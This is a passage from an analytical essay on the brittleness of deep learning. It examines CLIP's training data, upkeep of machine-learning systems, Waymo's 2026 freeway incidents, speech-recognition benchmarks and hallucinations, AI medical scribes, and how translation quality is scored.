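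But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artistic renditions had survived that removal. They sorted a large web collection by style and trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million pictures, nearly all of them photographs. It got only 17.8% of renditions right. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the figure rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 39.7% to 39.0%.

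Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings came from training on drawings. This doesn't matter for a product, because users with drawings get the right answer either way. But it means that CLIP's accuracy on drawings is much weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar inputs, since drawings were already familiar to it.

Some of the benefit does carry over to new styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on different mixtures of pictures and tested them on sketches:

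| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost all photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs plus four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some objects, but not those in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the objects in the test | 44.3% |

The other styles alone gave just over two fifths of the possible improvement. They did not help with quick doodles, apparently because doodles shared too few features with the rest. The third row is odd because adding sketches of some objects made the models slightly worse at recognising sketches of other objects. The researchers suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, which was to assume that any sketch showed an object they had already seen sketched. When the added sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A company that collects more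 data can therefore fix one weakness but introduce a new shortcut.

Marcus argued in 2018 that broadening the training examples was more useful for images than for language, and that it was no general solution. The first claim has dated badly, since large language models owe much of their range to the breadth of their training text, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper was likewise trained on a broad range of audio from the web. The second claim still looks right, because broader data extends the range of familiar inputs, often greatly, but still leaves some inputs outside it.

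### Monitoring and retraining

Even very broad training data describes the past. Slang changes, listeners' tastes drift and hospitals buy new scanners, so p can rise even though the model hasn't changed. Companies therefore monitor the live system and retrain the model on recent examples.

One simple check compares how often a model predicts each answer with how often each one actually occurs. If a spam filter flags 5% of messages and later reports suggest that 15% were spam, something has changed. A filter that flagged 15% of messages at random would pass this check, so engineers run it separately for different languages, countries or types of customer. They can also set limits on what the system does, for example with an alarm that goes off if the filter suddenly blocks far more mail than usual.

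All this is a continuing expense. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described the problem from experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the future work that engineers take on when they build something quickly. Sculley's team argued that machine learning brings all the upkeep of ordinary software and adds more of its own, because the data determines how the system behaves. They estimated that the learning code might make up 5% or less of a mature system.

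Their main difficulty was what they called the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." In ordinary software, a programmer can often repair one part without disturbing the others. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so a change in one can alter the importance of the rest. Suppose one input comes from another team's program, which has a constant error, and the model learns to compensate for it. When the other team corrects the error, the model goes on compensating, so its answers get worse.

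"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives another example, in which a shop is moving to new product numbers. During the changeover, engineers feed both the old and the new numbers into the model, which continues to rely on the old ones for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input that everybody thought was obsolete. The customers and products haven't changed, but the company has caused a distribution shift by changing the model's inputs.

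Marcus cited an earlier version of this work to support his warning about guarantees. Sculley's team were more concerned with the effort of keeping a system running, but both problems are linked to retraining. If a model still worked well when its inputs changed, engineers would have less reason to keep retraining it, and each retraining can introduce new faults.

### Operating limits

A product's operating limits are the conditions in which its maker intends it to run and regulators allow it to run. If a company cannot make a model work in snow, it can exclude snow from the product's operating limits.

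Lohn explains how the car industry calculates how reliable a part must be. Engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The combined rating sets the required reliability of the relevant part, from level A, very roughly one failure in a million hours, to level D, one in a hundred million. Where injuries could be fatal and nobody could intervene, a high-probability situation requires level D, a medium-probability one C, a low-probability one B and a very low-probability one A. Restricting driverless cars to dry, sunny places therefore lowers how reliable their vision in snow must be, because they will rarely encounter it, although their vision in snow does not improve.

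Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Its cars operate only in selected areas, and until November 2026 they used freeways in just five of 13, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Within those limits, the company reports that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These figures, given by Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

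On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

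Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with closed construction zones. It had paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in such zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). By late July it had updated the software to handle closures better and was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The November incidents followed about three months later.

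Waymo has since recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The California ban will last until the company shows regulators that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

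The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the recent freeway incidents, so they would have added no crashes to its statistics. Even if closures did cause crashes, they would barely change the average. If one mile in 100,000 passed through a closure, and Waymo's cars were a hundred times as likely as a human driver to injure someone there, the overall injury rate would rise only from 0.18 to 0.181 times the human rate, which still rounds to an 82% reduction.

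The case also exposes a difficulty with limits drawn on a map. A company can easily exclude Denver or the month of January, but a construction crew can close a lane overnight on a road that the cars have used a thousand times. To stay within a limit of that kind, the car has to recognise the closure, which is exactly what these cars failed to do. The only reliable limit left was to give up freeways altogether, and it was the regulator that imposed it. (A driverless car has many parts, so the incidents do not prove that a neural network was to blame.)

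Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by an earlier version. The same difficulty arises with any maintained product, because each update meant to improve the system also makes its old record a less direct guide to the version now in use. That is not a good reason to ignore 270 million miles, but the November failures did come after an update aimed at the same problem.

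### Backups and fixed rules

A system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts fail at different times. Suppose a camera misses an obstacle in one case out of 100, and so does a radar. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 cases. If half of the camera's misses occur in conditions where the radar also fails, both miss it about once in 200 cases. Lohn notes that under car safety rules, engineers can meet the strictest level, D, with two components that each meet only level B, as long as the components are suitably independent.

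It is hard to make several copies of the same network fail independently. D'Amour's team trained fifty image recognisers that often disagreed with one another, so a vote among them should remove some errors. It would not remove errors caused by a shortcut that all fifty had learned from the same pictures. A different kind of sensor or a hand-coded rule is less likely to make those errors.

Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one model can make a combination of models worse. Suppose model A misses 4% of cases and model B independently misses 5%, so that 0.2% of cases get past both. Engineers then retrain A so that it misses only 2%, but half of those are cases that B also misses. Now 1% of cases get past both models, five times as many as before.

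Fixed rules are also easier to check in advance. Lohn contrasts a learned driving system with conventional braking software, for which designers decide beforehand how the car should respond to each combination of radar signal and speed. Other engineers can read and test those decisions before anyone drives the car. A learned system computes its response only when the situation arises, after testing is over. It therefore makes sense to put a rule around a network even when the network is usually better, because the rule can prevent a few outrageous actions whatever the network outputs. But the rule helps only with dangers that somebody thought of, which was also the weakness of the old expert systems.

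### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Many models give each answer a confidence score. In selective answering, a company withholds the answers with the lowest scores and sends those cases to a person. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones.

Take a system that receives 10,000 inputs and answers 800 of them wrongly, an error rate of 8%. The company withholds 1,000 answers:

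| How the company picks the 1,000 | Errors removed | Errors among the 9,000 answers left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a useful confidence score | 500 | 300 | 3.3% |
| By a misleading confidence score | 100 | 700 | 7.8% |
| At random | 80 | 720 | 8.0% |

With the useful score, the company removes well over half of the errors by withholding a tenth of the answers. The misleading score is hardly better than picking answers at random, and the reviewers spend nine tenths of their time on answers that were already right. The company pays for 1,000 reviews in both cases.

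The reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 5% of the withheld cases wrong, they add 50 errors, and the complete service with the useful score makes 350 errors in 10,000, or 3.5%. The real figure may be higher, since cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

A confidence score can be useful on familiar inputs and misleading on unfamiliar ones, a risk that became clear when D'Amour's eye-disease system was tested on images from a new camera. A clinic might choose a sensible cut-off, then change its equipment and find that errors no longer score below it. Retraining can also make the cut-off unreliable, because the new model may give different scores to the same cases.

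Engineers can instead try to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some methods compare a new input with the training set, and others use signals inside the network. Lohn grants that this is valuable when there is a safe alternative, as in driver-assistance systems that return control to a human at the wheel. But engineers who can detect an unfamiliar input still don't know how the model will behave on it, and many systems have no safe way of declining to act. Lohn observes that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to swerve or keep going. If the camera's readings are in doubt, the car can continue using radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but it then depends on fewer sensors.

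Narrow applications look so dependable in large part because they can flag doubtful cases or pass them to a person. A transcription service can mark a word as unclear, and a translation company can send a doubtful sentence to a translator, and the only harm is a delay. Waymo also has remote staff who can help when its cars run into trouble, which led Reimer to call the service highly automated rather than autonomous. But they are of limited use when a car has not detected a problem or must react within half a second.

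### Judging the model or the system

Critics can fairly say that these practices hide brittleness. Users see a product that rarely fails and credit the model, though part of the credit belongs to the people who chose the data, set the limits and reviewed the doubtful cases. The work also has no natural end. Marcus cites the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou, who noted that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler ones with sound performance guarantees. Machine learning offers no comparable guarantees, so engineers cannot be sure how a network will behave inside a larger system.

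Defenders can reply that nobody judges other technology by its components alone. A car engine soon destroys itself without oil, but people consider engines reliable because changing the oil is part of owning a car. Lohn makes a similar point about deliberate attacks, that anybody who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Safety standards mostly apply to a whole function, such as braking, so engineers can achieve it with imperfect parts.

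The defenders of deep learning have the stronger argument about whether it is fit for narrow products. People use the whole system, so its failures are the ones that matter, and a company that spends money on monitoring is no more cheating than an airline that inspects its planes. For speech recognition and translation, the benefits are evidently large enough to justify the cost of upkeep.

But the same argument weakens the reply to Marcus's claim that models fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the whole system deserves the credit, a good service record is evidence about the whole system, and the record could be just as good with a brittle model inside. The comparison with engines is also imperfect. An engine's manual gives the range of temperatures in which it will run, because the manufacturer measured it. The corresponding list of conditions for a neural network is usually incomplete, and a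 company can believe it has dealt with a condition when it has not, as Waymo found between July and November.

The gap is widest for those who take a ready-made model and build on it. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that practitioners increasingly do this despite knowing little about what the models were trained on. The researchers tested several CLIP-type models in six specialised fields, on pictures degraded in ways realistic for each field, and found that robustness varied substantially. A factory that installs such a model to inspect machine parts gets the benefit of its broad training, but not the monitoring, operating limits or reviewers that made the same model dependable in somebody else's product. The factory may also have no way of knowing whether the training data included pictures like its own.

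## Speech recognition: near-human scores and uneven failures

Marcus accepted that deep learning suits speech recognition. Researchers can also measure its brittleness there fairly directly, by adding an echo to a recorded sentence or passing it through a phone line and counting how many more words come out wrong.

### From sound to text

For speech recognition, a microphone typically samples the air pressure 16,000 times a second. Software cuts the samples into overlapping slices about a fortieth of a second long and calculates how much energy each slice contains at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. A vowel shows up as a stack of bands, and an "s" as a smear at the high frequencies. A neural network can find patterns in this picture much as it does in a photograph.

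Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has a common design in two parts. An encoder turns the spectrogram into rows of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every item in its vocabulary a probability that depends on both the audio and the text so far:

P(transcript | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

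where the w's are the successive pieces of text. The earlier words help a great deal. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so only the context can decide between them. But the same arrangement lets the decoder produce a fluent sentence when the audio gives it almost nothing to go on, which is how a recogniser can transcribe things that nobody said.

### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with one that people have checked, using as few corrections as possible. The word error rate is then

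WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of dropped words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words actually spoken. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead.) Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, give the example of a child who said "he was searching for him everywhere". The recogniser's version was "they were shouting for him everywhere", which has three substitutions in six words, a WER of 50%.

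WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. In another of their examples, "ah yeah" became "I'm with breast", which has two substitutions and an insertion for two spoken words, a WER of 150%. One system transcribed the single word "Yeah" as a sixteen-word apology for being unable to listen to audio, a WER of 1,600%. Researchers usually calculate WER over all the words in a test set, so a few transcripts with many invented words can dominate the result. If a test has 100 clips of ten words each, and a recogniser gets 99 of them right but adds 500 invented words to the last, its WER is 50%.

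Even a word error rate (WER) of 3% can leave errors in many sentences. If each word had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a 20-word sentence would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real errors cluster in noisy passages and around unusual names, so they affect fewer sentences than this but damage each one more. WER also gives every word the same weight, so turning "no I can" into "no I can't" counts the same as missing an "um", although the consequences are very different.

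### From audiobooks to the open web

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, compared their recogniser Deep Speech 2 with people. They had two online workers transcribe each clip and counted the better attempt. On clean audiobook recordings, Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 5.15% and the workers 5.83%. With real background noise, Deep Speech 2's WER rose to 21.59% and the workers' to 11.84%. The workers also did better on accented speech. For American and Canadian speakers, their WER was about 5%, against 8% for Deep Speech 2. The two were nearly level on Indian accents, though, and both got more than a fifth of the words wrong.

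These results supported early announcements of "human parity", but the system had only matched paid amateurs listening to people read aloud in clear voices. In noise, it made nearly twice as many errors as they did.

A 2019 Google experiment isolates the effect of training data better. *AI is brittle*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, describes how Arun Narayanan and colleagues trained a recogniser on 60,000 hours of spoken search queries. Its WER was 4.9% on new search queries, 17.5% on telephone speech and 69.1% on YouTube videos. It was also 49.0% on audiobooks in a synthetic voice, which are acoustically simple, so difficult audio cannot fully explain the errors. Training on all 288,000 hours of the team's varied speech improved the results, but the WER on call-centre recordings was still 34.75%. Language Log estimated that human transcribers would differ from one another by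 only a few per cent on such material.

OpenAI took the same remedy further with Whisper, which it trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web. Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with an earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, that had learned to transcribe from audiobooks. Both had a WER of 2.7% on the standard audiobook test, but across about a dozen other English test sets, the earlier model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Like CLIP, Whisper had high effective robustness, probably in large part because its training data included more kinds of speech.

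### The best scores in 2026

Public test scores have become less trustworthy as evidence of how reliable speech recognition is. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) checked 11 models from a popular public leaderboard for signs of tuning to the tests. In one check they silenced names and numbers in the test recordings and looked for models that transcribed the missing words anyway. In another they looked for models that reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the 11, including several of the top scorers, failed at least one check.

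The same team, at the voice-AI company Hume AI, then tested 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of English recordings that it had kept private. ElevenLabs' Scribe did best overall, with an average WER of 6.72%. Results for the ten leading systems varied a good deal with the kind of speech:

| Kind of speech | WER of the ten leading systems |
|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.38–6.96% |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English | 6.58–12.96% |
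| Natural conversation between two people | 6.45–8.76% |
| Speech over music | 2.63–3.96% |
| Speech over noise, such as traffic or a busy restaurant | 12.46–19.51% |

The best system got more than 93% of the words right in conversation, even though people interrupt themselves, trail off and talk over one another. Accuracy also varied with mood. Scribe's WER was 7.81% on excited or laughing speech but 4.15% on negative, agitated speech such as anger and fear, and all ten leading systems showed the same pattern. Ayllon and his co-authors suspect that training recordings contain too little laughter.

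The table has two limitations. The human raters produced the reference transcripts by correcting drafts from models, so any error they missed would count as correct. And without human scores on the same clips, it is hard to tell whether models failed because the speech was unfamiliar or because it was hard to make out. Restaurants are an ordinary setting, and training data now include plenty of noise, but some of the words in the restaurant clips may be unintelligible to anyone.

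### WildASR

Tay and colleagues, at the company Boson AI, did check whether people could understand their recordings, and human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on a sample. Their benchmark, WildASR, tests seven recognisers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, varying one factor at a time. The recognisers were Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1.

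For the acoustic tests, the researchers took recordings of people reading aloud and of people in conversation, and damaged both in the same ways. The average English WERs were:

| Condition | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Landline audio compression | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile-phone audio compression | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Distant microphone (4 to 16 metres) | 15.8% | 26.0% |
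| Echoing room | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Clipping, as when a microphone is overloaded | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Noise inserted in gaps between words | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The first row gives the most telling comparison, because nobody had tampered with either set. The error rate was nearly five times as high for ordinary conversation as for reading aloud. Conversation is one of the most common kinds of speech, so this gap matters outside the laboratory. Some of the 19.9% error rate for conversation may come from scoring conventions, since transcribers differ over whether to keep every "um" and half-finished word, a difficulty that Tay and colleagues acknowledge. Ayllon's team tested several systems, including newer versions of some of these, and found a median WER of 9.64% on conversations across all of them, though it used different recordings.

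The 87.6% error rate comes from a test in which the researchers cut into each recording at three or five places and inserted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds of steady synthetic noise. Real calls contain crackles and pauses full of background hum, but probably seldom in this form and several times in one short utterance. The noise hardly affected read speech. In conversation, it raised the error rate for Chinese only from 14.6% to 24.9%, but raised the rates for Japanese and Korean to about 140%. Rates above 100% mean that systems were inserting large amounts of text, so a few transcripts with very long insertions may account for much of the English figure too. This is hard to check because the researchers publish English results for each system only on read speech. Even a strong system, Gemini 3 Pro, had an average error rate of 61.2% on this test across the four languages.

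Where results for each system are available, they show that most recognisers coped well with a landline or a distant microphone, and that a different one failed badly in each condition. The landline average WER of 10.4% is mostly due to Qwen2-Audio, which had 48.3%. The other six averaged about 4.2%, hardly more than their 3.8% on the unaltered recordings. With the distant microphone, Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0% and the other six averaged 6.6%.

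Phone compression affects practically every call, and people routinely talk to smart speakers from across a room, though rarely from 16 metres. The clipping test flattened the loudest 40% of the signal's range, which is severe. WildASR does not report how often each condition occurs, so its scores cannot be combined into an overall error rate for a product.

Lohn's experiment left open whether a smooth average decline conceals abrupt individual failures. A test of Qwen2-Audio by Tay and colleagues bears on this question. As they gradually increased the echo, the model's overall error rate rose gently, but the error rate at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of clips exceed, rose faster. The average therefore looked tolerable while some clips were already being transcribed badly. Tay and colleagues suggest finding the point where the 90th-percentile error rate begins to climb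 and using it to decide when a product should decline to transcribe.

Every system did poorly on very short utterances, with WERs from 38.7% to 73.9% on English clips of fewer than six words. These figures overstate the problem, because a single mistake in a two-word clip counts as 50% and a product would often have the surrounding conversation to help. Short utterances still matter, though, since people often speak to voice assistants in single words such as "yes", "stop" and "next".

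### Accents and ages

WildASR also compares groups of speakers. The seven systems had WERs between 2.2% and 6.8% on English with various accents, and between 0.2% and 2.9% on speakers aged 50 or over. On children, the WERs were much higher, between 18.2% and 29.4%. When the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the same sentences in a child's voice, Whisper's WER was only 3.7%, against 21.7% for the real children. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, so a company that tested its product with them would badly overestimate how well it recognises children's speech.

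A good score in one language did not reliably predict a good score in another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the seven on English-speaking children and the worst on regional Mandarin accents, with an error rate of 62.5%. Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest error rate on those accents, 7.5%, probably because it had trained on more Chinese speech. Results could also depend on how the instruction was worded. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction in ten equivalent wordings, its error rate on Chinese children had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, though the wording made almost no difference in English.

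*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition of British accents in a setting closer to a real product. The researchers, who work at the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people in quiet surroundings reading out questions that a customer might ask a bank, and tested 11 recogniser set-ups on the recordings. The average WER was 6.0% on the clean recordings. In simulated conditions, it rose to 12.9% over a telephone line, 20.0% with other people talking and 28.6% in the hardest condition, which combined the effects of a device, its audio compression and a quieter voice. The paper doesn't estimate how many customers would meet the hardest condition, though a phone on speaker at the far end of a kitchen table might come fairly close to it.

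Gaps between accents were mostly smaller than gaps between conditions. The best recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, had an average word error rate (WER) of between 10.2% and 11.8% for each of four accent groups across all the conditions, and did worst on Southern English speakers. A live assistant cannot wait for the end of a recording, so the team also ran the model on one-second chunks. Its WER on Scottish speech then nearly doubled, from 11.4% to 22.2%, while the other groups' rates rose by one to three points. Checking the model for accent bias before that change would have given an engineer no reason to expect this.

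The recognisers often missed the words the bank needed. They got the name of one common retailer right only 56.3% of the time, and the phrase "last quarter" was correct in 43.3% of transcripts. "Sixty" sometimes became "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about sixty days of spending might get a confident answer about six. Still, the lower a set-up's WER, the more often the assistant tended to make exactly the right request (the correlation between the two was −0.93).

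Error rates can look much worse for less well represented accents. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested older open models on 57 speakers from Nepal. Whisper Large had a WER of 38.15%, against a published 3.0% on audiobooks. The recordings were mostly clean, but the two figures come from separate tests that may have used different scoring rules, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of accent alone. The age of the models probably explains part of the gap, since the leading systems in Ayllon's test stayed below 13% on a group that included Indian and other South Asian accents.

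### Sentences nobody spoke

When a speech recogniser misrecognises a word, the transcript usually shows signs of the error, such as a word that makes no sense in context. Hallucinated text, however, is fluent, so a reader who was not present has little reason to doubt it.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these invented passages included something harmful, such as imaginary violence or made-up details about a person's health. They were more common in recordings that had long stretches without speech, and people with aphasia tend to pause for longer.

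This fits the way the decoder works. During a silence the audio favours no particular word, so the probabilities depend mostly on which words tend to follow the text so far. WildASR deliberately tests the same weakness with noise-filled gaps and with truncated clips, which the researchers cut off in mid-sentence. Very short clips can also cause hallucinations. One contained only the words "so Putin took the", but the transcript added "measure of the West" and a further clause about what he decided next. WildASR measured hallucination by changes of meaning rather than wrong words, and found rates between 6.1% and 12.4% on truncated English clips and between 20.5% and 38.5% on very short ones. Koenecke's 1% is a better guide to ordinary recordings, since the WildASR clips were chosen to be difficult.

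Hallucinations barely change average scores. If a system adds an invented ten-word sentence to the transcript of one of a hundred ten-word clips, the word error rate rises by one percentage point, about as much as if the system had missed ten "ums" across those clips.

### Medical scribes

Speech recognition may now matter most in doctors' surgeries. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note. The Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that about 40% of British GPs say they have used one.

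AI scribes have substantial benefits. An NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, while appointments became 8.2% shorter. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) quotes these figures without disputing them, although it is critical of scribes and Gooch, a doctor, has stopped using his. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) describes the summaries as highly accurate overall but warns that products differ widely and none is perfect.

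Some patients have found errors in notes written by AI scribes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts. One came from a healthcare professional who noticed a wrong diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. Another patient, who has a communication disability, found notes that did not match what they had meant to say. A third, however, thought a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case in which the scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the sheaths around the nerves. In WER, this counts as one dropped word, although it reverses the meaning of the result.

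These stories show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often, because people volunteered them. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

Ontario's government tested AI scribes on recordings of two simulated consultations before approving them. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 60% of the approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 systems hallucinated information and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. Two consultations are too few to give an error rate, but the test was, if anything, lenient, because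 the vendors produced their notes out of sight of the evaluators and could have run the recordings several times. Ontario also did not ask for the results of any tests for bias, such as bias against particular accents.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these audits in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

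The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors rather than 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained a failure. Such a review would find failures in doctors' own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. They also cite an apparently independent comparison with more human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored eleven AI products below people on every aspect of quality.

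Many of these failures have little to do with recognising speech. One of Fox's three products received written transcripts, so its errors must have arisen in the summarising. Most of the consultations were also ordinary. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the view of Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, that errors are more likely when several people are in the room or when the patient has a complex history or limited English. Failures in those conditions would be brittleness in the critics' sense, but inventing an examination when writing up a routine phone call is a failure in an ordinary case.

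### Claims (a) and (b)

Critics have good evidence for claim (a), that deep learning models fail on unfamiliar inputs. The clearest case is the Google recogniser, where the same model's error rate rose from 4.9% to 49.0% on audio that was acoustically simple but unlike its training data. The best current case is children's speech, since people understood the WildASR recordings well and no system came close to matching them. But the evidence does not show that models generally collapse outside their training data. Most systems lost little accuracy on landline calls, and broader training has helped systems handle many accents and much everyday conversation.

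These results fit Marcus's complaint about unpredictability better than the idea that accuracy simply declines in harder conditions. Nova 2 coped with speech over a landline but failed on speech from across a room, while Qwen2-Audio did the reverse. Nobody could have predicted either failure from the systems' scores on clean speech, which were almost identical at 6.0% and 5.8%. A company can find such weaknesses by testing, but it has to test the particular system in the language and set-up its customers will use.

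Claim (b), that the models are therefore unfit even for narrow products, is false as a general statement about speech recognition. A transcript with 6% or 7% of its words wrong is good enough for searching a meeting or following a video with the sound off, and someone dictating a message can see the errors and correct them. The claim has more force for products that act on a transcript before anyone reads it, such as a bank's voice assistant that transcribes "sixty" as "six".

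Scribes fall in between, because a clinician is supposed to check each note. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said a clear commitment to such checks would make them more comfortable with the technology. But checking uses up some of the time the scribe saves, and a busy doctor can easily overlook a missing word in a fluent sentence. Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had read the note.

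## Translation: saturated tests and the sentences that still fail

Dietterich cited the success of machine translation when he argued against Marcus in 2018, and it has become more successful since. The best systems now translate ordinary text so well that researchers struggle to build tests hard enough to tell them apart. But when about three hundred people looked for sentences that these systems get wrong, they found thousands.

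### How translation works and how people score it

A neural translation system writes one word or piece of a word at a time, much as Whisper does, but its probabilities depend on a source text instead of a recording. The specialised systems of the 2010s learned these probabilities from parallel text, meaning text people have already translated, such as European Union laws. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text in many languages, so they depend less on existing translations.

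Translation is harder to score than speech recognition because a sentence can have many good translations. The oldest automatic metrics measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference, usually a human translation. BLEU, the best known, checks how many of a translation's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday". "They put the meeting off until Friday" means the same, but only four of its seven words and two of its six word pairs match. "The meeting was not postponed until Friday" means the opposite, but six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs match.

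Learned metrics avoid some of this. They are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how a person would score a translation, and some need no reference translation. But these metrics can be brittle too. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, note that they generalise poorly to languages and subjects they were not trained on.

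Human ratings are still the standard. In one common scheme, raters mark every error, and each major error loses 5 points, each minor one 1 point and each punctuation error 0.1. In another, they mark the errors and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Raters often disagree. When Almaghout and colleagues compared people who had marked the same translations in 2023, agreement was 0.51 on which stretches of text contained an error and 0.10 on which passages had no errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averages over hundreds of passages are steadier, but the score for a single passage depends partly on who rated it.

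### The failures of 2017 and 2018

Early neural translation was brittle in the way critics describe. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), trained separate German–English networks on law, medical documents, software text, the Koran and film subtitles, then tested each on all five. The network trained on law had a BLEU score of about 31 on new legal text, about 12 on medical documents and less than 3 on subtitles. An older statistical system trained on the same laws scored about 34, 18 and 6, so it also did badly on unfamiliar subjects, but not as badly.

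The individual outputs were stranger than one would expect from the scores. The law network translated the German for "Look around you" as "Sughum gravecorn", and the Koran network translated it as "Take heed of your own souls". The second error is worse for a user because it is good English and gives no sign of a mistake. A network trained on all five collections translated the sentence correctly.

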